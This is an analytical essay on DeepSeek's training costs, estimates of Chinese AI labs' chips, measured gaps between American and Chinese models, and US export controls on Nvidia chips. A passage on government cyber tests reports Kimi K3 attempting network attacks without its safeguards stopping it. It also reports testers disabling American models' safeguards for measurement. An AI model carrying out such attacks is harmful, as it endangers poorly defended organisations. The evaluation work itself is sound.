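By this measure, V3 cost $5.576 million and R1 added $294,000, or 5% of the $5.87 million total. Because R1 starts from V3, the $294,000 covers only a small part of what it cost to produce R1.

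DeepSeek's figures for V3 are consistent with each other. By the standard estimate, training the model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is roughly 340 trillion operations a second per chip, which is about a third of the H800's theoretical peak in 16-bit arithmetic and an ordinary rate for a large training run. This consistency doesn't prove that the figures are true. Amodei took the $6 million at face value but noted that outsiders can verify the model's size and not the number of tokens it was trained on. Training on more tokens would have cost proportionally more.

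The V3 total leaves out salaries and hardware purchases, as well as earlier research and experiments. V3 learned some of its reasoning from the outputs of an early R1-type model, and the 5,000 hours of final adjustments are far too few to include training that model. The R1 figure omits preliminary experiments with a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips. The cost of any failed runs would also be missing, but V3's main training seems to have had no such failures, since the engineers reported that they never had to go back to an earlier version and restart from there.

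DatacenterDynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* objects that DeepSeek did not rent its servers and that it carried out more than one training run. Amodei's estimate of about $1 billion for 50,000 chips implies about $20,000 per chip, so the 2,048 chips for V3 would have cost about $41 million to buy. But V3's main run occupied them for less than two months, and DeepSeek could use them for other work afterwards, so rental value is a sensible measure of what one run costs. The $5.576 million is therefore a reasonable estimate of what a team that already knew how to build V3 would pay to train it again. It excludes the cost of working out how to build the model, though many people compared it with the entire budgets of American companies.

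### Estimates of DeepSeek's chips and spending

The most widely cited estimate of DeepSeek's total resources comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. Its *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that DeepSeek has access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and has ordered many more H20s, a later chip that Nvidia designed for China. It puts the total investment in servers at about $1.6 billion, almost 290 times the headline cost of V3, and the cost of operating them at $944 million. DeepSeek shares the chips with its parent, High-Flyer, which also uses them for trading. High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, according to Wccftech's *AI markets were deceived to believe in DeepSeek low training costs*.

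Summaries of the estimate differ. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Debates* gives about $1.3 billion for servers, more than $500 million for the chips, and a fleet of about 50,000 Hopper chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. Amodei first referred to 50,000 H100s, then corrected himself. The correction matters because H800s and H100s make up only 20,000 of the total. The other 30,000 would have to be mostly H20s, which are less efficient for training, and some of those may still have been on order.

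SemiAnalysis based its figures on its own model of chip supply, not on DeepSeek's accounts. Amodei said he could not be certain of the 50,000-chip figure. DeepSeek's papers document only the 2,048 H800s that trained V3, 512 H800s for R1, and an unspecified number of A100s. The size of DeepSeek's fleet is therefore uncertain by a factor of more than twenty, and people also disagree about whether the company obtained all its chips legally.

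Amodei used the higher figure to argue that DeepSeek was not much more constrained than the major American laboratories, because he guessed that they had only two or three times as many chips, and that its total spending was not vastly different from theirs. If DeepSeek had only 10,000 chips, its American rivals would have had 10 to 15 times as many, and its results would be harder to reconcile with the view that compute decides the race. Even 10,000 H800s would have been more than enough for V3, since they could have done all the work in the table in about 12 days. The remaining chips matter because they allowed DeepSeek to experiment and to serve users.

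### Was the cost on trend?

Amodei argued that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year. American companies had developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o about a year before V3, so he expected an equally good model to cost three to four times less by the end of 2024. V3 was also weaker than those models, by what he estimated was a factor of about two in training compute. He concluded that V3 could have cost about eight times less than they did and still have been on trend.

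The expected saving depends on the yearly gain in efficiency, *g*, and the age of the older model in months, *m*:

expected saving = *g*^(*m*/12).

Published estimates of *g* vary considerably. The table applies them to the 7–10 months by which Amodei thought V3 trailed the American models.

| Source of the estimate | Gain per year | Saving after 7 months | Saving after 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
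| 2020 paper by Amodei's team | 1.68× | 1.4× | 1.5× |
| Pilz and colleagues, algorithms for classifying images | 2.5× | 1.7× | 2.1× |
| Amodei's guess in January 2025 | 4× | 2.2× | 3.2× |
| Mertens and colleagues, a fixed, rather low score, 2022–25 | 5× | 2.6× | 3.8× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2.8× | 4.5× |

The actual ratio is known only roughly, because Amodei would not give a more exact figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet than "a few $10M's". If Sonnet cost $20 million, V3 was 3.6 times cheaper. At $30 million the ratio is 5.4, and at $50 million it is 9. The expected saving was 3.2 to 4.5 times, so V3 was roughly on trend if Sonnet cost $20 million, a little better than the trend at $30 million, and about two to three times better at $50 million.

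Amodei's allowance for V3's weaker performance doubles the expected saving to between 6.3 and 8.9 times. V3 then falls short of the trend unless Sonnet cost more than about $35 million. The result depends heavily on this factor of two, which Amodei chose and called generous to DeepSeek. Some allowance is fair, because DeepSeek's own tests placed V3 slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet on software engineering tasks and behind both Sonnet and GPT-4o on factual knowledge in English. V3 did better than both in mathematics. But Amodei had already allowed for part of the difference by comparing V3 with models 7–10 months older instead of the best models of December 2024.

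Costs in dollars are also an imperfect measure of algorithmic efficiency, since they depend on what each company pays for its chips. The number of operations used in training is a cleaner measure, and it can be estimated when developers publish the size of their models and training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months before V3, is a dense model that uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens, using at least 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 11 times as many as V3. V3 still came out ahead in DeepSeek's tests. Even if algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, five months of progress would reduce the operations needed by a factor of only about 2.1.

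V3 was far ahead of the trend relative to the leading open model. But that comparison overstates DeepSeek's advance, because Meta had chosen a simple and expensive design, and the closed laboratories may have been using more efficient ones for some time. V3 surprised people partly because the best American laboratories no longer disclosed how efficient they were.

Amodei was right that V3 fitted an existing pattern, and right to reject the idea that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. But his evidence did not fully support calling V3 "on-trend at best and probably not even that". In an interview with ChinaTalk he said, more mildly, that V3 had important innovations but was on the same curve of falling costs. One of his own examples suggests that costs were falling faster than he guessed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed GPT-4 on almost every test 15 months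 after GPT-4's release, at about a tenth of the price, which means the price fell more than sixfold a year. Prices also reflect profit margins, however, so this is only rough support for the estimate by Ho and colleagues.

### Algorithmic progress and a lead built on compute

By the end of 2026, Anthropic itself was emphasizing algorithms more. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He disclosed that most of the Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That threshold is about 30 times the figure for V3, and lower than most outsiders had assumed.

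Kaplan's data include three Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, that were almost equally good at predicting text after the first phase of training. But they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The difference in scores came from later training, mainly reinforcement learning of the kind that turned V3 into R1.

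This seems to conflict with the finding by Mertens and colleagues that compute explained most of the performance at the frontier. Their data end in March 2025, when reasoning models were still new, so both findings may be correct for their periods. Kaplan's statement also covers only "most" models. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and guessed that one used about three times that number. Scale may therefore still matter most for the strongest models.

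At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, 10²⁶ operations would take about 81 million H800 hours. SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had 20,000 H800s and H100s in early 2025, and a fleet of that size could do the work in a little under six months. In principle, DeepSeek already owned enough chips to train most of the Claude models that Anthropic would release in 2026, but it lacked the methods.

Finding those methods also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

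speed of algorithmic progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

A laboratory with ten times the research compute of an equally well-staffed rival would make progress 2.8 times as fast. If the ratio is two or three, as Amodei guessed for early 2025, it would progress only about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, but the model gives an idea of how a lead in chips can become a lead in algorithms, and of how much smaller the second lead would be.

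A final training run was a very small share of total spending at Anthropic, the leader, as it was at DeepSeek. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At V3's cost per operation, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $160 million, or less than 2% of that sum. Research and serving customers must account for most of the rest.

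Chinese developers, too, have relied on scale as well as efficiency. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, came close to the frontier in 2026 with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, four times as many as V3. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek with R1, did not offer K3 at a discount.

An advantage in algorithms lasts only until rivals have the same algorithms, and Anthropic appears to take that risk seriously. When the independent evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". The lead-based account therefore depends more on its claim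 about secrecy than it did in January 2025. Chip controls can slow a rival's experiments, but a rival doesn't need to run an experiment if it already knows the result.

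## Measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models

DeepSeek's own tests put R1 roughly level with o1, and outside testers agreed that it was close. *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025), a review of Chinese AI by the testing company Artificial Analysis, describes R1 as the first open-weight reasoning model competitive with o1. R1's lag in months is harder to determine because, as with every later measurement of the gap, the answer depends on the choice of tests and the rule for counting.

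### How far behind R1 was

The longest consistent series comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmark tests into a single score. A statistical model estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, so the index can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 by definition, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

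In the September 2026 edition of the index, R1 has 139.7 points, and there are three defensible ways to measure its lag behind American models. R1 came out 4.3 months after the last American frontier model that it beat, OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini, which was released in September 2024 and has 136.6 points. It came out five weeks after the full o1, which was released in mid-December and scored higher, at 142.7. A straight line through the scores of the leading reasoning models reaches R1's level in mid-November 2024, which gives a lag of about two months.

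R1 did worse on other tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, compared models for SemiAnalysis on benchmarks prominent in each period. For early reasoning models, these included contest mathematics and a set of very specialised academic questions. R1 started 12.1 points behind. DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after OpenAI released the first version of o1.

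These are all backward-looking lags, which measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, contrasts them with the forward-looking lag, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. For R1, that lag can now be measured. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, with an ECI score of 147.1. No Chinese model scored higher until Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in late January 2026, nine months after o3's release and 13 months after its announcement. R1 therefore made China look closer than it turned out to be.

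### Epoch AI's lags in months

To measure the gap, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model on each day and finds the most recent American frontier model it matches or beats, treating differences of up to one point as ties. The lag is the time since that American model came out. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4.

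A lag defined this way grows by one day every day until the follower releases a better model. China's lag was 4.3 months when R1 appeared and had grown to 8.4 months by 27 May 2025. The next day, the updated R1 tied with o1 and cut the lag to 5.3 months. A lag measured on the day of a Chinese release will therefore be shorter than the average.

The table applies the same rule to the September 2026 scores. On the day each model came out, the American lead is the difference between its score and that of the best American model then public.

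| Chinese model | Release | ECI score | American lead, points | Lag, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek R1, updated | May 2025 | 142.0 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | 12.5 | 8.5 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 8.2 | 6.0 |
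| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, updated | August 2026 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 8.0 |

DeepSeek fell further behind after R1, and by the summer of 2026 the best Chinese models came from other companies. Most of these scores have a margin of error of about two points either way, which is equivalent to nearly two months of progress at the frontier. The 12.5-point lead over V4 Pro is also partly due to timing, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 the day before.

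Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones. This is almost the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. From January to late May 2026, open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, compared with the three months Epoch AI had found for 2023–25.

Epoch AI's data support a lag of four, six or seven months, depending on the measure. The four-month figure uses a generous rule. Epoch AI repeatedly resamples the benchmark results at random and recalculates the scores, and an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's actual score has to be higher, the lag is six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, or roughly seven months of progress, since frontier models have gained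 about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Epoch AI warns that these figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

### CAISI's evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models for the US government. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025, CAISI found that the company's models were behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

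The gap varied greatly with the type of task. CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking includes scores for two models released six days apart in May 2025, the updated R1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. R1 did better on graduate-level science questions, by 81% to 79%, and on a mathematics contest, by 73% to 67%. But it fixed only 45% of a set of real software bugs, against 67% for Opus 4, and scored 36% on a test of exploiting known security flaws, where Opus 4 scored 67%.

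CAISI gave no lag in months until it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the frontier, at the level of GPT-5. It adapted a method from educational testing called item response theory, in which exam results reveal both the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question. Here the students are AI models. If model *i* has ability *θ*ᵢ and task *j* has difficulty *δ*ⱼ, the probability of success is

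*p*ᵢⱼ = *σ*(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task succeeds half the time. The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal *e* raised to the power *θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ. A given difference in ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, easy or hard. CAISI converts abilities to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, so the ratio of their odds is

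3^((1260 − 800)/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5.

In a later report, CAISI said that every 400 points on the scale represents a tenfold increase, which would make the ratio about 14. The two scores are based on nine tests, and the results of each test show where the difference lies.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics contest (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 97% |
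| Mathematics contest (SMT 2025) | 99% | 96% |
| Expert-level scientific reasoning (FrontierScience) | 79% | 74% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, held-out) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, held-out) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

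DeepSeek's own technical report used a different set of tests, on which V4 performed about as well as American models released two months earlier. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly.

CAISI's method has weaknesses too. It gives five fields equal weight, but it used only one test of V4 in abstract reasoning and one in cybersecurity. Those two tests produced two of V4's three worst results and carry two fifths of the weight, while the three mathematics contests together carry one fifth. Nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench, because its tasks are secret. CAISI is also part of the US government, which wants American companies to lead.

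V4 also scores within a point of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's independent index, which gives a lag of eight and a half months. But V4 was probably not China's best model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored almost two points higher. According to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, K2.6 and a model from the Beijing company Zhipu performed about as well as V4 on most public benchmarks. Eight months was therefore a good estimate of DeepSeek's lag, but somewhat too long for China as a whole. CAISI (2026) found that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.2, had capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which had come out six months before.

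### Gaps of a few percent

The gap looked very different when measured in percent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely", though it also noted growing doubts about the reliability of benchmarks. It reported a 2.7% gap on Arena, based on votes by users who compare answers from two anonymous models.

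A percentage gap between Arena ratings has no clear meaning because the ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage gap without changing any predictions of users' preferences. The difference in points is more informative. If the leading model is rated 1,500, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, and by the standard rating formula users would prefer the leader in about 56% of comparisons. That advantage is small, but it reflects what users notice in ordinary conversations, where many requests are too easy to reveal differences between two strong models.

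Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence publish another series of estimates. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) puts the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in China Daily, reports that it was around 3% by October. The series relies on LiveBench, a set of questions with objectively checkable answers in subjects such as mathematics, coding and language. LiveBench's maintainers regularly replace questions, so models have less opportunity to learn the answers in advance. Its results are therefore harder to dismiss than those of an ordinary public benchmark, but the questions are still mostly short, self-contained problems.

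### How 3% and eight months can both be true

Under CAISI's formula, a large difference in ability can produce a small difference in scores. If GPT-5.5's odds of success are 12.5 times V4's on every task, the difference in their success rates depends on how hard the task is.

| V4 Pro's chance of success | GPT-5.5's chance of success | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 48 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
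| 90% | 99% | 9 points |
| 97% | 99.8% | 3 points |

On a test that V4 has nearly mastered, the better model can lead by only about three points, but the same difference in ability produces a lead of more than 40 points on harder tasks.

Saturation doesn't fully explain the difference, because V4 came within 7 points of GPT-5.5 on fixing software bugs and within 5 on scientific reasoning, where neither model was near the maximum. It trailed by 33 and 34 points on the two held-out tests. Developers can prepare for a public benchmark by training on similar tasks, and if its questions leak into the training data, a model may reproduce memorized answers. CAISI's held-out tests prevent this. They also require different skills, so part of the difference may come from weaknesses on unfamiliar or longer tasks rather than from preparation for the public tests. Distillation could also produce this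 uneven pattern.

The measured gap also depends heavily on which fields a benchmark covers. An average over mathematics contests would make V4 look about one month behind, and an average over hacking tests would make it look much further behind. The 3% gap is more useful to someone who wants help with homework or a short program, and the eight-month estimate to a government worried about cyberattacks or automated research.

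### Kimi K3 as a second trial

The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, setting off the same argument that R1 had. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Arena users ranked it first for designing web pages, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tied with Sol in the general text ranking. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 points on its Intelligence Index, third in the world and three points behind Fable 5. A week later, DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported that China's lag had shrunk from as much as five years to a few months.

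Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or the use of software tools. None covered cybersecurity, biology or very long documents, and the only math problems were fairly easy. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, Epoch AI found that K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

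The blogger calculated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American models closest to it in score on Artificial Analysis's index, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch AI's. Tool use and short programming tasks, which are K3's strengths, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, while success on hard tests counts for more in Epoch AI's. If both trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the first index but never on the second.

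British and American government testers examined K3's hacking ability before Moonshot published the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. In one, a model receives 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and tries to turn each into a working attack. Complete success means the model can run any code it likes on the target machine. K3 never achieved this, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

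The second test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, the best American models reached 28.5, and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven out of ten for the strongest American models.

These results don't fit the simplest theory about public benchmarks, because the test with the Chrome flaws is public. Moonshot may not have trained K3 for such work, or may have lacked the means to. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. The testers called the comparison preliminary. They estimated K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark, switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and used a simulated company that had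 no defenders.

A lagging model can still be dangerous. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if somebody gave it initial access. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

K3 did better in later estimates than in the hacking tests, but worse than in the launch-day rankings. In Epoch AI's September scores, it trails by 5.3 months, the shortest lag of any model in the table above since the updated R1. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their own tests of long practical tasks, but they preferred Fable for daily work. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to how easy it is to train for public benchmarks.

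They also argued that open models take half as long to catch up in each new period. Open models took eight and a half months to match the first reasoning model. Claude Opus 4.5 began the current period, in which models work as agents (carrying out long tasks with software tools), and Kimi K2.6 overtook it in 4.8 months. But GLM-5.2 needed six months to pass GPT-5.2, the strongest model on their tests at the start of the period. By that comparison, the catch-up time fell by less than a third. Both figures also measure the time taken to pass an older model, when the American companies had already moved on to newer ones.

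### Readings after Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

The apparent convergence ended on 27 October 2026, when Artificial Analysis introduced a harder version of its index. According to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, questions or answers that are not public now account for 60% of the score, up from 45%, and four complex tasks for agents make up 55%. The leading American model scored 58 points and the leading Chinese model 46, a relative gap of 21%. Less than three weeks earlier, China Daily had reported a gap of 3%.

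DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a small, fast model, scored 28% on the new index's software engineering test, the best result of any open model. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46%. On a test of autonomous scientific research, V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Most other open models scored below 10%.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then released new models in November. By 8 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points and GPT-6.2 Astra had 62. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, released five days earlier, scored 47 and ranked twelfth. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol and Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet 5.5 also beat it, with 57 and 55. In January, three Chinese models were in the top ten, and the best was only four points behind the leader.

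The rise from four points to 18 exaggerates the trend because Artificial Analysis changed the test in between. The rise from 12 to 18 since October is a fair comparison because both figures come from the same version, but it covers only six weeks, in which three American companies happened to release their new models. The gap in points also can't be converted into months without scores for older American models on the new tests. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) mentioned a possible lag of up to nine months in late November, which would be slightly longer than CAISI's estimate for V4.

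Chinese models had also lost some of their cost advantage. In the December results, GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 per task, while Zhipu's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 and scored 15 points lower. A cheap model can become expensive if it needs many more steps to finish a task. DeepSeek was an exception. The programmer Simon Willison had pointed out that the July version of its V4 Flash cost about three cents per task, a tenth as much as models of similar or lower ability. CAISI found a smaller difference between V4 Pro and the similarly capable GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

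### What public releases leave out

All these lags count from the day a model becomes public, so they understate the American lead if American laboratories wait longer than Chinese ones to release their models. Some American models have been released months after they were finished. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01's account of the company's documents. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations in April, and released Fable 5, a closely related model, to the public in June. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that 114 days passed between the end of training and public release, assuming that Anthropic had finished training in mid-February.

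Chinese laboratories may wait much less time between finishing a model and releasing it. The forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* guesses that Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it, and argues that the real gap was about six months, although the gap between public releases was under two. With the same correction, K3's lag would rise from 5.3 months to 8.6 if the American models it matched were released 114 days after they were finished and K3 was released after 14. This is probably an upper estimate, because Anthropic held Mythos back for unusual reasons, chiefly the model's skill at hacking.

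Delays between training and release are not new. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 218 days after it finished training the model, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Measurements of the gap from that period therefore need at least as large a correction as recent ones, so the existence of unreleased models is not by itself evidence that the true gap has grown.

The lead of the hidden models is harder to measure. Anthropic published a score for Mythos Preview on its own version of the capabilities index, and scaling01 converted it to about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, with a range of 158 to 166. The best public model in late February, GPT-5.3 Codex, scored 156. On 23 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored close to Mythos. On this evidence, Anthropic's best internal model led every public model by about five points for about two months. In July, scaling01 also supposed that Anthropic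 and OpenAI had already trained their next models and were holding them back, which would have made K3 look closer to the frontier than it was.

### A steady lag and a growing difference

In Gan's scenario, a constant lag hides a growing difference in capability, and the same effect appears in the measurements. Epoch AI's index rose by about 6 points a year before the first reasoning models and has risen by about 14 a year since. A seven-month lag therefore equaled 3.5 points at the old pace and equals about 8 at the new one. The table of Chinese releases roughly fits this pattern. The American lead was 3 to 5 points at the three releases from 2025 and 5 to 12.5 at the five from 2026, although the ranges of the lags in the two years overlapped.

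Task length gives a more concrete measure of the gap. scaling01 estimates that the longest software tasks models can usually handle, measured by the time a human would need, double in length about every four months. At that rate, a follower eight months behind can handle tasks only a quarter as long as the leader can. When the leader can do one hour of work, the follower can do 15 minutes, and when the leader can do 32 hours, the follower can do eight. The ratio is the same, but the 24-hour gap may matter more to an employer or an army than the 45-minute gap. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lag would limit the follower to tasks one sixteenth as long.

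Whether the lag is growing is less certain. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cited CAISI's April 2026 chart as evidence of a widening gap, but Kimi K3 narrowed the gap three months later. Huxiu's article attributes the setback in November partly to American laboratories using AI to speed up their research. Under human supervision, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's model development tasks in February 2026 and 26% in August. That would be an early sign of the compounding that the lead-based account predicts. But R1, V4 and K3 each changed the apparent trend for a few months, and the next Chinese releases could too.

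## The chip record and the effect of export controls

How close the next Chinese releases come to American models will depend partly on which chips their developers can use. R1 was a poor test of American export controls on those chips, though many commentators judged the controls by it. The controls were more than two years old when R1 came out, but DeepSeek says it trained both V3 and R1 on the H800, which Nvidia could lawfully sell to China until November 2023.

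### What Nvidia could sell to China

The Commerce Department's rule of 7 October 2022 covered a chip only if it reached two limits at once. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the limits as 600 gigabytes a second for connections with other chips and 4,800 for total processing performance (TPP), which combines speed and precision:

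TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

The H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the limit. Nvidia could still make an exportable version by slowing the connections without reducing its processing power.

Government sources told CSIS that officials had expected Chinese customers to have to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, because designing a new chip usually takes years. But Nvidia builds electrical fuses into its chips so that it can disable defective parts after manufacture. It blew some of these fuses on finished A100s to slow their connections and sold the result as the A800. The H800 needed only minor redesign.

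Officials noticed the problem within a month, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), or by December 2022, according to CSIS. The government did not revise the limits until October 2023, and the change took effect on 17 November, so the H800 gap lasted more than 13 months. In the revised rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security defended the short notice it had given in 2022, saying that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and components.

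The 2023 rule covered every chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, regardless of connection speed, and also weaker chips that packed a lot of processing power into a small area. Nvidia responded with the H20. It has less than a sixth of the H100's processing power, but its fast memory makes it useful for running trained models. In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence for the H20 as well. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that this led to a multibillion-dollar charge for Nvidia's inventory. In August the administration agreed to grant licences in exchange for 15% of the revenue.

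The American government then went further and allowed sales of the H200, which has the H100's processing power and more memory, for a 25% fee. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy from presumed refusal of licences to case-by-case review. Exporters must show that their sales will not delay chips for American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the shipments. Sales of a chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number sold for use in the United States.

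| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | When Nvidia could sell it to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Until October 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | Until November 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | Never |
| H800 | 15,800 | Until November 2023 |
| H20 | 2,360 | Without a licence until April 2025; with one from August 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | With a licence, from January 2026 |
| B300 (Blackwell generation) | 56,000 | Never |

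The export controls were several policies, some of which tightened restrictions while others loosened them. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best chip available in the United States had 23.6 times the processing power of the H20, but only 3.54 times that of the H200. The ratio was also 3.54 under the first rule, in 2022, which allowed the H800. American policy in early 2026 was therefore as permissive as the first rule in processing power per chip, although the licence conditions and the cap on volume were new.

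### Why the rules did not stop V3

Export controls restrict new purchases but don't affect chips already in China. DeepSeek trained V3 about a year after the H800 ban, on 2,048 chips that it had probably received before the ban took effect. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in the year to October 2023 exceeded $9 billion, including chips with little use in AI. At $20,000 each, V3's chips would have cost less than 0.5% of that.

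DeepSeek would have had a reason to lie about its hardware if it had used smuggled H100s. But CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson's point that many of V3's design choices make sense only for a chip with slow connections. This is good evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, though it does not rule out H100s elsewhere in the company. Amodei noted that any H100s DeepSeek had must have been smuggled, while Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls.

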